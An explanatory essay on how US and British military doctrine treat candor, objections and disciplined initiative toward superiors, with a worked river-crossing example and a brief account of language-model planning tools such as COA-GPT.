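# Candor and Disagreement with Superiors in Mission Command, and What Changes When the Commander Backs an AI Recommendation

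## What do mission command and candor ask of an officer?

In mission command, a superior states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The American and British armies teach it in their doctrine, the official guidance on how they fight. Officers are expected to carry out a superior's decision wholeheartedly, and also to show candor, which means telling the superior what they believe to be true, even when it is unwelcome. Candor often takes the form of an objection, which is a disagreement stated with reasons to the person who will decide or has decided. Armies are now trying out software that drafts parts of a plan, so an officer may disagree with a proposal that a machine produced and the commander already likes.

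### Commanders, staffs and orders

A commander holds legal authority over a body of troops. Under the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019), that authority comes with rank or assignment and belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters. A captain usually commands a company of about a hundred soldiers, a lieutenant colonel a battalion made up of companies, and a colonel a brigade made up of battalions. These commanders form the chain of command, which carries orders down and reports up. A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate but remains accountable for how the subordinate uses it.

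From battalion upward, the commander also has a staff of officers who analyse, advise and write plans but do not command the units involved. A colonel can therefore face disagreement from both staff officers and subordinate commanders. Staff officers work in the same headquarters as the colonel and see the plan while it is still being developed. Subordinate commanders often do not see it until it is an order, and they have to carry it out with their own soldiers.

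An order is a spoken, written or signalled instruction from a superior to a subordinate. Under mission command, it should state the result wanted and leave the method open. Its core is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. The U.S. Army wants soldiers two levels down to be able to remember the intent, and warns that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. *MDMP & Risk* (Barton, 2025) advises staffs to leave particular routes and objectives out of the intent, because subordinates will need it most when a bridge is gone or the enemy is somewhere unexpected. Barton gives the example of the D-Day airborne landings, in which very few units landed where they should have, but the troops still blocked the approaches to Utah Beach and secured the river crossings at Carentan.

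Intent alone can also fail. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls watching a British tank and infantry force train under a commander who issued only intent. Both tank companies attacked hard and within that intent, but on a wide front and at different times, and the enemy destroyed them one after the other. Commanders must therefore judge how much freedom to give. The U.S. Army expects tighter control for a river crossing or a helicopter assault, where many units must coordinate their movements, and looser control for a pursuit.

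### From Prussia to the American and British armies

The U.S. Army traces mission command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. The reformers concluded that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and needed authority to act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, turned this into a method. He held that no plan is certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so a senior commander should order only what is essential. After wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote this approach, called *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), into its 1888 regulations. The army expected leaders to act on the situation as they saw it, even against earlier instructions.

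Under American regulations of 1905, an order was not to "trespass on the province of the subordinate". Mission command developed unevenly in the United States after that. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, point to Civil War generals, to Cold War generals who studied how outnumbered German forces had fought on the Eastern Front, and to Iraq and Afghanistan, where central control could not keep up with events. In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior American officer, published a white paper that led to a rewriting of doctrine, after which "mission command" meant a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems all at once. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, explain that the 2019 manual narrowed the term to an approach to command.

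The British Army adopted mission command late, after a decade of argument. According to *Brits on a Mission*, an essay written in March 2025, British corps commanders in Cold War Germany had spent years preparing a detailed defensive battle and did not want battalion commanders to start showing initiative. General Sir Nigel Bagnall argued that defence alone could only produce a stalemate, and that winning required commanders who could spot an opening and exploit it. The debate ran from roughly 1985 to 1995 and ended partly because the sceptics retired. Since then, according to the essay, British officers who do not hold mission command dear have lacked professional credibility. That pressure to agree fits awkwardly with a doctrine that tells officers to think for themselves. The war in Ukraine has reopened the debate, though *Brits on a Mission* predicts that mission command will survive.

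### The planning cycle, and where disagreement can enter

Suppose a division orders a brigade to keep an enemy reserve out of a town on the far side of a river. The brigade's colonel and staff will work through the seven steps of the U.S. Army's military decision-making process, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) describes in detail.

After receiving the mission, the colonel alerts the staff, divides the available time and sends the battalions a warning order so they can start preparing. Under a long-standing rule, the headquarters may use one third of the time and must leave the rest to the units below. A battalion commander can object even at this stage, for instance by pointing out that the timetable leaves no daylight for reconnaissance.

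In the next step, mission analysis, the staff works out which tasks the division's order contains, what limits apply, and what it knows and what it merely assumes. An assumption is something likely to be true that planning cannot continue without, and the staff should try to turn it into a fact. Here one assumption is that the bridge still stands. Questioning it now takes almost no effort, and every later step will depend on it. The staff also drafts the criteria for judging rival plans before any plans exist, which Barton explains as a guard against bias. An officer who thinks the draft criteria give too much weight to speed should say so now, because the same complaint made later will sound like an attempt to favour a particular plan. American planning doctrine suggests giving mission analysis 30 percent of the planning time, but in Pitts's experience staffs tend to hurry through it.

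Then the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate plans for the commander to choose from. One might cross at the bridge and another at a ford upstream. The staff tests each plan in a wargame against a thinking enemy, then compares the plans and recommends one. This should be the best time to find faults, but Pitts observes that the wargame usually happens in the middle of the night and that participants soon answer "no change" to everything. Pitts suggests that someone respond by asking whether they are sure. A single remark can expose a flaw. As a company commander, Pitts once heard an operations officer point out on the map where the tanks would fire from, and replied that a large hill stood between that spot and the objective.

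The colonel then decides and the staff writes the order. Discussion continues as subordinate commanders brief their understanding back to the colonel and the whole force rehearses. Pitts ranks these stages by how awkward it is for a gap to come up. A gap that comes up when the staff briefs a course of action is no trouble. At a back brief it is inconvenient but fixable. At the rehearsal, with everyone standing on the terrain model, it is awkward, though the headquarters can still send out a fragmentary order, which is a short amendment. During the operation it is even harder to deal with, and some gaps come to light only in the review afterwards. But information tends to improve over the same period, so the company nearest the river will know most about the bridge when speaking up is most disruptive.

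Language models have begun to do part of this work. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write new text on request, and a planning tool adds military doctrine and the mission's documents. Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, describe how their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used such tools in a training battle. The tools pulled tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, drafted warning orders, and turned a planner's twenty-minute spoken walkthrough into a first-draft brigade order half an hour later. Some of the output was fluent but wrong, with control measures that did not exist and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. The brigade did not use the tools to develop courses of action because its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, thinks language models do not really understand three-dimensional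 space, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Army scientists are nonetheless trying to use language models for that task. Goecks and Waytowich's *COA-GPT* (2024) introduced a tool that takes in doctrine excerpts and mission details and returns courses of action. In July 2026 the Army tried it out at a large exercise in California as a way for planners to generate and compare options, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). A tool's output becomes an endorsed AI recommendation once a commander openly favours it, whether or not an order has followed.

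### Advising, departing and refusing

If the brigade at the river learns that the bridge is down, what an officer may do about it depends on when the news arrives and what order is in force.

Suppose the brigade's engineer spots the collapsed span in a drone photograph while the staff is still comparing courses of action. The engineer tells the colonel that the bridge plan will fail and recommends the ford. This is advice against a plan, since there is no order yet to disobey. The colonel may reject the advice, perhaps because a bridging unit is already on the road, and the engineer then helps make the colonel's plan work.

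Suppose a colonel orders a crossing at a bridge, intending to keep the enemy reserve out of a town, and the enemy blows up the bridge overnight. The captain of the leading company arrives with a dead radio and two hours before the reserve can reach the town. The captain takes the company across a ford instead and reports once the radio works again. The U.S. Army calls this disciplined initiative, meaning action within the commander's intent when orders are absent or no longer fit the situation. It treats this as a duty, subject to tests that depend mainly on urgency and on whether the subordinate can reach the commander. The captain doesn't disagree with the colonel, and assumes, without being able to confirm it, that the colonel would also choose the ford in this situation.

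Suppose the radio comes back, the colonel hears that the enemy has mined the ford, and the colonel orders the captain to march prisoners across first to find the mines. The captain must refuse because the order is unlawful, even if it is clear, up to date and might work. If the colonel instead orders the captain to rebuild the bridge under fire, the captain may think the plan wastes lives and should say so. But a bad plan is not in itself unlawful, so the captain must carry it out if the colonel insists.

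Confusing candor with initiative does damage. An engineer who argued for the ford on Tuesday and lost cannot lead a column over it on Wednesday and call that initiative if the bridge is still intact. The colonel heard the argument and decided, and nothing has changed since. A captain who sits at the gap for two hours trying to raise headquarters makes the opposite mistake, treating a decision that events have forced as advice that needs an answer. Commanders can also make a mistake by treating an objection raised in planning as a refusal to obey.

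Some cases fall in between. If the colonel ordered the crossing there knowing the bridge might be lost, the captain has to judge whether the colonel had already allowed for that. The captain can do so only if the colonel explained the reasoning beforehand.

### Why delegation depends on candor

The U.S. Army justifies mission command on the grounds that no one person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision in a battle, and that the people closest to events often understand them better. A colonel who accepts this stops prescribing routes and timings, but also loses a source of information, because a commander who dictates every movement learns quickly when one fails. Commanders who direct in detail need honest reports too, but one who leaves the method to subordinates has fewer ways of noticing that the plan rests on a false assumption, and depends on them to point it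 out.

The rest of the force also depends on these reports. When the captain switches to the ford, the artillery and the neighbouring companies believe the company is at the bridge until someone tells them otherwise. The colonel can work out what the change means for everyone else and send support to the right place only after receiving a report.

The U.S. Army tells commanders to let people share ideas that contradict those of their superiors "without fear of reproach". A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on mission command lists trust and open dialogue among the key attributes of successful commanders and headquarters. These passages set out how officers should behave but are not evidence that they follow the guidance.

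Pitts gives a small example of initiative without candor from a training area at Hohenfels in Germany. An airborne battalion had just rehearsed a night attack on a town, which four companies were to enter by the same route. When the battalion commander asked for final questions, one company commander asked who would go first. The senior officers worked out an answer on the spot and left. The four company commanders stayed behind, found the other serious gaps in the plan, divided up the objective and agreed who would fire where. They did this well enough, but they reported none of it up the chain, so the battalion's leaders still did not know how their own battalion would take the town.

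## What does US doctrine tell an officer who disagrees?

U.S. Army doctrine calls for officers to act on their own judgment and to speak up, but its guidance on acting is much more exact. It gives officers tests to apply when their orders no longer fit the situation, and a default if they are still unsure. An officer who thinks during planning that the colonel is about to choose a bad plan gets plenty of encouragement to say so but very little instruction on how. The Marine Corps fills part of that gap with a short rule about when to argue and when to stop.

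### Which manuals are current

The Army sets out its principles in Army Doctrine Publications (ADPs). The two most relevant here are ADP 6-0, *Mission Command*, and ADP 6-22, *Army Leadership and the Profession*, both dated 31 July 2019. Neither seems to have been replaced. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026) still listed both 2019 editions in March, with two sets of changes to the leadership manual. That table is an unofficial draft and would be weak evidence alone, but a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper also cited the 2019 *Mission Command*, from the Army's own publications site, in October 2025.

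The Army puts procedures in field manuals (FMs). FM 5-0 covers planning, and FM 6-0 covers how a headquarters runs. The Army issued new versions of both in 2022 and appears to have published another edition of FM 5-0 in November 2024. According to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, FM 6-0 now covers only the command and control system, which consists of people, processes, networks and command posts. Its predecessor, the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), is still easy to find online but is no longer in force.

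In May 2025, *Army publishes doctrinal primer on the profession of arms* (Stenson, 2025) announced the release of FM 1, a primer on the military profession. *This We'll Defend*, an article in the Army War College's War Room, describes FM 1 as a narrative declaration and not doctrine in the traditional sense. The two ADPs therefore remain the texts to read closely.

### Acting when an order no longer fits

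Disciplined initiative begins when an officer realises that the orders no longer suit the situation. The enemy may have done something unforeseen, or a worse threat or a better opportunity than any in the plan may have appeared. The U.S. Army then treats initiative as "required, not just permitted". It opens this passage with a line from its 1941 field regulations, which held that inaction deserves harsher censure than an error of judgment.

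The captain has at least two things to weigh before moving. One is whether the benefit outweighs the risk of desynchronising the operation, which means disrupting the coordination between units. A move that looks obviously right to the captain can do serious harm elsewhere. Suppose the captain wants to use a ford a kilometre upstream. The artillery may have planned a barrage on the far bank there, assuming no friendly troops would be nearby. A neighbouring company may be counting on the captain's machine guns to cover its own crossing at the bridge.

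The other is whether the move serves the higher commander's intent. The colonel wants the enemy reserve kept out of the town, and crossing at the ford helps with that. If the captain crosses and then spots an undefended supply column heading the other way, chasing it might be good soldiering, but it would leave the road to the town open. Even though the opportunity is real, the captain should let it go, or at least ask first.

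Whether to ask first depends mainly on urgency. If there is time, the captain tries to reach the colonel, reports the new situation and recommends a course of action. If the captain can't get through, or the chance will be gone in minutes, the captain must depart from the order. A captain who is unsure whether to call or act should act, as long as the action stays within the intent.

In most organisations, a junior person who is in doubt is supposed to check with the boss. The Army tells officers to act instead, because delay is so dangerous in battle. But this applies only when a captain knows what the colonel wants and doesn't know whether there is time to call. It doesn't help a captain who is unsure what the colonel wants, since the permission to act depends on staying within the colonel's intent.

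On ordinary days the procedure is simpler. Subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses permission. The U.S. Navy calls a similar arrangement command by negation. The colonel's silence counts as consent, whereas an officer who sends a recommendation normally waits for an answer. In practice one message can both recommend a plan and report the intent to carry it out. "Bridge down, crossing at the ford at five" gives the colonel the news, a proposal and a chance to veto it, and the captain doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the colonel vetoes the plan, the captain doesn't cross.

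All of this still applies under tight control, as in a river crossing. But the more closely the units depend on one another's timing, the more damage an unannounced change can do, and the stronger the case for calling before making one.

The Army's example of initiative is the American parachute landing in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered the 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The example shows initiative well, but it is an easy case under the Army's own tests. The plan had already broken down, so there was little left to desynchronise, and the paratroopers could not have asked anyone for permission. The tests matter more to a captain when most of the plan still works.

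### Objecting while the commander is in the room

The same manual discusses disagreement elsewhere and in a different tone. The discussion is part of a passage on collaboration under "shared understanding", one of the Army's seven principles of mission command. There the Army promises that people may contradict their superiors without reproach. It also wants commanders to accept that they do not know everything and that even the most junior subordinate may have something to teach them.

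Most of the obligation here falls on the commander, who has to build a climate of candor, visit subordinates, listen to counterarguments and avoid mannerisms that undercut an invitation to speak. The Army concedes that effective collaboration is impossible unless commanders enable it. For subordinates, the wording on speaking up is much weaker than the wording on initiative. A captain must act when the order no longer fits, but a staff officer who spots a flaw in the draft order only "must feel free" to mention it.

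The leadership manual goes further. MITRE's *Breakout Session 3 Exemplary Leadership* (2021), a set of conference materials, quotes the version with the first set of changes, in which Army professionals "candidly express their professional judgment to subordinates, peers, and superiors." This makes candor part of being a professional, which is closer to a duty. But it is still a description of good conduct, and an officer can agree with it completely and remain unsure what to do when the colonel has just praised the bridge plan.

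The U.S. Army treats candor as a way of showing moral courage, which falls under personal courage, one of the seven Army Values; candor is not a separate value. *Army Leadership and the Profession* defines moral courage as standing firm on principles and convictions, and says leaders should do this "regardless of the consequences". *Mission Command* instead describes a climate in which people share ideas without fear because the commander has removed the reason for it. The two manuals are compatible, since *Mission Command* is mainly advising commanders and *Army Leadership and the Profession* is advising everyone who works for them. But an officer whose commander has not created that climate must rely on courage alone to speak up. Paolozzi's Army War College monograph, *Closing the Candor Chasm*, calls candor the missing element of Army professionalism.

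The leadership manual lays out steps for responding to an order that seems unlawful. A leader should understand the details and the original intent, seek clarification from the person who gave the order, take legal advice if the question is complex, and refuse if clarification does not resolve the objection. For ordinary orders, the default is that a leader carries out a superior's decision with enthusiasm. The same chapter mentions standing firm and disagreeing with a supervisor on ethical grounds, but it has no comparable steps for a lawful plan that an officer thinks will fail, although that is surely the more common kind of disagreement.

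One of the chapter's stories touches on disagreement with a superior. In Italy in April 1945, Lieutenant Vernon Baker's company had stalled under machine-gun fire, and Baker had destroyed several enemy positions. With two thirds of the company dead or wounded and no reinforcements in sight, the company commander ordered a withdrawal. Baker protested that they had to stay and fight. The Army rightly holds Baker up as an inspiration, but the account does not record how the commander answered him or whether Baker was right about the tactics. It shows that brave people sometimes argue with their commanders, but gives a lieutenant little guidance on how to do so.

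An older U.S. Army training circular gives staff officers somewhat more practical advice. It says they should put full effort into a recommendation even when they expect the commander to reject it, because the work still serves the commander. They should also develop several sides of an issue and avoid biasing the evaluation criteria in favour of any course of action. The circular warns that a five-minute answer for the commander may take ten hours of staff work.

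These rules about preparing advice prohibit two ways of avoiding a disagreement. A planner who knows the colonel likes the bridge could develop the ford plan so poorly that nobody would choose it. Or a planner who dislikes the bridge could skew the criteria so that the ford scores higher. Either way, the planner avoids an awkward conversation and the colonel gets a distorted comparison. A planner who followed the circular's advice would enter the briefing with two properly developed plans and an honest recommendation, but would still have to discuss any disagreement with the colonel.

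In the Army's guidance, neither the passage on collaboration nor the chapter on character covers whether the planner should object in front of the whole staff or privately afterwards, whether the planner may raise the point again after a first "no", or whether the colonel owes the planner a reason. The Field Grade Leader's *Support Your Commander*, an essay of advice for officers, says that learning the right time and place for disagreement takes years of trial and error, as one would expect if the written guidance doesn't cover the question.

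It makes sense for doctrine to set tests for changing a plan alone but not for objecting to one during planning. A captain who changes the plan alone can get people in the next company killed, while a planner who raises a mistaken objection wastes a few minutes of a meeting. The captain also needs rules because the colonel is out of reach, whereas the planner can ask. The planning process already provides occasions for criticism, and a detailed protocol might make people speak less by turning every doubt into a formal event.

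These reasons explain why the Army doesn't test whether an objection is worth making, but they do less to explain why it has so little on what happens next. The planner probably stays quiet for fear of annoying the person who runs the meeting, and rarely because speaking might harm the operation. The promise of no reproach comes from that same person. Silence also works against the planner. A captain who reports an intention over the radio goes ahead if the colonel says nothing, but if a planner says nothing in a briefing, the colonel will usually take it as agreement and the bridge plan goes ahead.

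So far, this section has compared the ADPs, which set out principles. Any procedure for pressing an objection would more likely be in FM 5-0 or FM 6-0, and a clear rule in either would narrow the gap between the guidance on initiative and the guidance on disagreement. The principles would still differ, because the Army requires initiative and sets tests for it but treats disagreement as a matter of climate and character.

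That difference affects the staff most. In an article for War Room, Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired Army colonels, criticise the 2019 manual for building mission command around the commander, even though many officers and sergeants lead without holding command. Their complaint is about leadership in general, but it applies here too. A company commander who loses the argument over the bridge may still be able to use the ford if the bridge goes down, but the staff engineer has no company to take there. Giving advice is almost the engineer's whole job, so the engineer depends on the least detailed part of the doctrine.

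### The Marine Corps rule

The Marine Corps' basic manual, MCDP 1, *Warfighting* (1997), says that until the commander has reached and stated a decision, subordinates should consider it their duty to give honest professional opinions, even ones that contradict the senior's. Once the commander has decided, they must support the decision as though it were their own. Seniors must encourage candor and must not hide behind their rank. The manual also condemns yes-men, who comply readily to get ahead.

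This rule settles two points that the Army leaves unclear. Speaking up is a duty, so the engineer who keeps quiet about the bridge has done something wrong, not just missed an opportunity. The duty ends when the colonel states a decision, which everyone in the room can observe. A colonel who nods along to the bridge plan or calls it promising hasn't yet decided, so the engineer should keep talking. The rule also helps the colonel, who can tolerate a fierce argument knowing that it will end with the decision.

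Army officers seem to hold much the same norm as a matter of custom. An article from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) urges soldiers to tell the truth as they see it, even to the people who evaluate their work, while accepting that the commander makes the final decision. *Support Your Commander* says more bluntly that it is not the staff's place to second-guess the commander once he or she has chosen. The Army's leadership manual contains both halves of the Marine rule. The line about carrying out decisions with enthusiasm covers the second half, and several separate passages cover the first, but they don't specify when an officer should move from one to the other, as the Marine rule does.

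Joint doctrine, which applies to all the services, has a looser equivalent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff paper calls for open dialogue and lets the commander decide when that dialogue ends.

The Marine rule also has weaknesses. It ends debate once the commander decides, so a commander who dislikes argument can decide early. If a colonel announces at the first planning meeting that the unit will cross at the bridge, the debate is over before the staff has looked at the ford. The instruction to encourage candor is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the same colonel to follow it.

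Supporting a decision as one's own surely includes telling the commander when the facts behind it have changed, because anyone would want to know that about their own decision. Suppose the colonel chooses the bridge at noon and a drone photograph arrives at one showing that the span has collapsed. An engineer who says "the bridge is down" is giving a report, even if a literal reading of the rule might seem to require support for the bridge plan. Saying "I still think the ford was better" would reopen the argument. Many real remarks will fall between those two, and an officer who still disagrees after the decision may also have formal channels, which raise separate questions about where obedience begins.

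### Milley's "disciplined disobedience"

The best-known American statement on the subject came from General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff and most senior officer. At an event in Washington on 4 May 2017, he argued that subordinates need to know they may disobey a specific order to accomplish its purpose. *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports his example of an officer who is ordered to seize Hill 101 in order to destroy the enemy, but arrives to find the enemy on Hill 102. Milley wanted that officer to take Hill 102 without calling back to ask.

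Milley said the disobedience had to serve the purpose of the order, which means the superior must have explained that purpose. It also took a lot of judgment and could not be "willy-nilly". *Three Things the Army Chief of Staff Wants You to Know* (Barno and Bensahel, 2017) adds, from the same event, that the officer must act with trust and integrity and be morally and ethically correct. Barno, a retired general, had conducted the interview. The phrase made headlines, but Barno and Bensahel point out that one of Milley's predecessors had endorsed "selective disobedience" in the late 1970s.

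By the Army's own definitions, the officer on Hill 102 is hardly disobedient, because the order no longer fits and the new action serves the commander's intent. But Milley's version leaves out contacting the commander. Under the 2019 manual, published two years later, an officer with a working radio and a few minutes to spare should try to do that first. Milley was thinking of future wars in which units would be out of contact for long periods, and in that situation the two positions agree. When the radio works, the manual's version is better, because the general may have an unstated second reason for wanting Hill 101, such as using it as an observation post for the next day's attack. The officer can't learn that from the stated purpose but could find out in one short conversation.

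A harder objection, with some basis in Milley's own remarks that day, is that this approach rewards only people whose disobedience succeeds. He said an officer who disobeys in a disciplined way to achieve the higher purpose would get "the pat on the back". But Army Times also quotes him on subordinates a commander has trusted with a task and a purpose: "If they fail, you fire them." He wanted to encourage the freedom to fail, "except it depends on the failure", and gave the Battle of the Bulge as an example of a failure too large to count as a teachable moment.

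Suppose two lieutenants are ordered to take Hill 101, but both learn that the enemy is on another hill. With the same information, both decide to attack that hill instead. One meets thirty tired soldiers and takes it. The other runs into an unreported reserve and loses half the platoon. Their judgment was equally good, so if the Army praises the first and relieves the second, it is mostly judging their luck. Other lieutenants who see this have to choose before they know how things will turn out, so many of them will take Hill 101, find it empty and report that they carried out their orders.

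Milley had a partial answer. He said officers can be fired for obedience too, if they knowingly walk "over the abyss" by completing one task after another without achieving the purpose. If commanders applied this evenly, following an order that no longer served its purpose would be as dangerous to a lieutenant's career as departing from it. It is hard to believe they would, because a superior shares the blame when a lieutenant fails while following the order, but can point to the order when a lieutenant fails after disobeying it.

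A fairer standard would judge the decision on what the officer knew at the time. The U.S. Army partly supports this by asking commanders to underwrite good-faith mistakes, but it asks this of them in training, before the unit goes into combat. For combat, it offers only the more general assurance that subordinates should know their commander will back their decisions. The lieutenant who lost half a platoon needs that assurance most, but a commander will also find it hardest to honour in that case.

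Captain Ryan Scott, writing for the Modern War Institute in response to an earlier speech in which Milley had floated the same idea, asked how a commander can tell beforehand which leaders to trust with disobedience. Scott proposed looking for character, especially empathy, a readiness to accept risk, and an understanding of what victory means beyond the immediate fight. The leader Scott has in mind fears missing an opportunity more than being reprimanded. This approach avoids the problem of luck because the commander decides whom to trust before knowing the result, but it also makes the freedom to disobey depend on the commander's opinion of the person. Scott had doubts about how many officers would use that freedom, and quoted a saying among fellow officers: "do what you feel your rank can handle."

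Milley admitted that the Army preaches mission command but micromanages in practice, and said no "magic pill" will change its officers' habits when a war starts. Orsi and Mundell make the same complaint about the 2019 doctrine. They reviewed 52 research projects on mission command by Army War College students, who identified bureaucracy on base as one obstacle to it. In focus groups, battalion and brigade-level commanders and senior sergeants said they lacked confidence in the expertise of captains and majors at running things on base. Orsi and Mundell write that when something goes wrong, the Army tends to create a checklist and make the whole chain of command approve similar decisions in future. They mention that soldiers have had to complete a travel-risk worksheet before going on leave. A captain who has spent ten years under rules like that would be trying disciplined disobedience for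 the first time in combat.

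## How do British and other doctrines treat challenge to a superior?

The British Army's *Followership Doctrine Note* (August 2023) has a one-page appendix of practical advice for officers on disagreeing with a superior, which the American leadership manuals lack. Under this advice, an engineer who thinks a colonel's bridge plan will fail may do better to raise the problem privately than in a large meeting. If the colonel rejects the objection, the colonel should explain why, and the engineer should then accept the decision. The note also allows for "intelligent disobedience" of an order in rare cases, which is much harder to apply.

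### From feedback to disobedience

The British Army defines followership as willingly accepting the influence of others to achieve a shared outcome. Everyone from private to general is a follower, because everyone has a superior. The Army wants followers who think for themselves, and gives them a "duty and responsibility to challenge". This is stronger than the wording in the American manual on mission command, in which a staff officer "must feel free" to speak. It is closer to the Marine Corps rule that honest advice is a duty until the commander decides.

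The Army treats challenge as a spectrum, with feedback as the mildest form. For example, after a river-crossing exercise, a captain might tell the colonel that the order came too late for the company to scout the bank in daylight. The captain should say this to improve the next exercise, suggest something the colonel can act on, and consider how the colonel will take it.

Constructive challenge, in the middle, includes questioning an established view, offering a different one, pointing out mistakes and holding someone to account. The engineer's argument for the ford is of this kind. The Army wants "high intellectual friction and low social friction", so the engineer and the colonel should be able to argue hard about the bridge and stay on good terms.

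The most extreme form of challenge is intelligent disobedience, in which a subordinate deliberately decides to disobey an order because circumstances require it. The captain with the dead radio who crosses at the ford comes close to this.

Placing all of these on one line suggests that they differ only in degree, when they also differ in who makes the decision. However hard the engineer argues, the colonel still decides where the brigade crosses, whereas the captain at the ford has taken over that decision. An officer who loses an argument could therefore see disobedience as the next step. Under the Army's own guide, the officer should accept the decision, but one who remembers only the diagram might miss that.

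The Army makes challenge a duty because people tend to obey authority and copy the group around them, and it accepts that its own hierarchy and regimental loyalties strengthen both habits. It cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a researcher told them to. It also uses a classification by the management scholar Robert Kelley, who sorted followers by how active they are and how independently they think. "Yes people" work hard but don't question anything. "Survivors" back whatever looks safest for themselves, and "cynics" see the faults in a plan but only complain about them.

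Loyalty is the value most likely to keep an officer quiet, so the Army explains it in detail. Its example of misplaced loyalty is the killing of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi civilian, in British custody in 2003. An official report on abuse in Iraq described a "wall of silence" from soldiers protecting one another, and called this a lack of integrity. The Army asks commanders to see an objection as a loyal act, since the objector and the commander both want the task to succeed. But the worry about loyalty remains. Lieutenant Colonel Dean Canham spent two years running the Centre for Army Leadership, which wrote the Note. In *Leading on Leadership*, Canham (2025) recalled people asking whether making loyalty a core value might lead soldiers to stick by leaders regardless of what they do.

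The Army also discourages silent disapproval. Raising an eyebrow while the colonel gives directions can undermine the colonel and spread dissent, without giving the colonel an objection to answer. The Note quotes William McRaven, a retired American admiral, who says that a follower who disagrees should tell the commanding officer so professionally, rather than go back to the team room and roll their eyes.

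### What the guide asks of each side

The guide advises the person objecting to be polite, give reasons and evidence, keep to the point, and speak before changing course becomes too difficult. For the engineer, that means questioning the bridge during mission analysis rather than at the rehearsal. The guide also suggests that a one-to-one talk or a small meeting may be more suitable than a big one where people are taking positions and expect a decision.

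The superior has more duties than the subordinate. The colonel should make it known that objections are welcome and build opportunities for them into the headquarters' routine. When the engineer objects, the colonel should hear the whole argument and take it seriously, without expecting a ready solution. If the colonel still prefers the bridge, the colonel should explain why, with evidence where necessary. The colonel must never belittle the engineer or sideline them afterwards. Superiors should also help junior colleagues take an objection to someone more senior.

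This settles much of what the American manuals leave to custom. The engineer knows where to raise the point and can expect a reason if the answer is no. Under the Marine Corps rule, a commander who dislikes argument can end it by deciding early. The British guide makes this harder, because officers should accept a decision once the superior has considered all reasonable challenge, and a colonel who announces the bridge plan at the first meeting hasn't done that yet. But the colonel still judges what counts as reasonable, and so can still cut argument short.

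Following the advice about private talks can hide how many officers share a doubt. Suppose the engineer, the intelligence officer and the logistics officer all doubt the bridge. If each sees the colonel alone, each may assume the other two are happy with the plan. The colonel may then hear three minor worries and not realize that most of the staff seriously doubts the plan. If one of them had spoken up in the meeting, the others could have joined in. But a colonel can change course more easily without an audience, and some officers will speak only in private. The colonel could get most of both benefits by hearing the objection alone and then putting it to the whole staff.

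The line about not expecting a solution is also easy to forget in practice. Langley Sharp, another former head of the leadership centre, spoke to a business audience in January 2026. According to CRF's *TL&L Summary Notes* (2026), Sharp suggested that leaders ask people to bring potential solutions along with their problems. This is a good way to develop junior officers in routine work, but it could silence an engineer who knows that the bridge won't carry tanks and doesn't know where else to cross.

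The promise of safety is the hardest to keep. The Army wants units to have psychological safety, the Harvard scholar Amy Edmondson's term for a shared belief that a team is safe for taking interpersonal risks. In its most developed form, people can challenge the status quo without reprisal or damage to their reputation. Yet the Army also warns that unconstructive or disrespectful challenge could look insubordinate. An engineer deciding whether to speak can't know beforehand how the colonel will see it, and has most reason to worry when the colonel is someone who most needs to hear objections.

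Gary Allen, a British officer, described the problem from the commander's side in an article for Wavell Room, a British defence website. While commanding a Gurkha battalion, Allen held discussion groups with junior soldiers and found that some stayed quiet in front of the person who wrote their annual reports. When they could post anonymously through an app, they raised many relevant and challenging points. Allen wondered whether the cause was a flawed leadership style, the risk to promotion or the deep respect for seniors in Gurkha culture. One commander's experience can't separate these causes, but it does show that some soldiers stayed quiet even after their commander invited them to speak, as the guide recommends.

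### From the Iraq inquiry to the Army

The guide began as advice for people in government. Sir John Chilcot, a former senior civil servant, chaired the official inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, which published its report in July 2016. That November, he told members of parliament that senior officials should "take their courage in both hands" and be more willing to challenge ministers (Foster, 2016, *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants*).

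The Ministry of Defence responded to Chilcot's report with a handbook, *The Good Operation* (2018). Drawing on the report, *The Good Operation* states that the government had been prone to groupthink, in which people conform so much in their thinking that they make irrational decisions. It attributes this to too little challenge and diversity of thought. According to the ministry's publication page, the handbook combines a Cabinet Office checklist with the ministry's own guide on reasonable challenge.

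Its main readers are officials who plan and oversee military operations. It tells them to test their assumptions with red teams, independent groups that look for weaknesses in a plan, and with "pre-mortems", in which planners imagine that the operation has failed and work out why. It also lists warning signs, including that the desired result looks less and less achievable, or that something is obviously wrong but nobody is questioning it. Anyone who notices such signs should speak up, and the ministry adds that this "is not optional".

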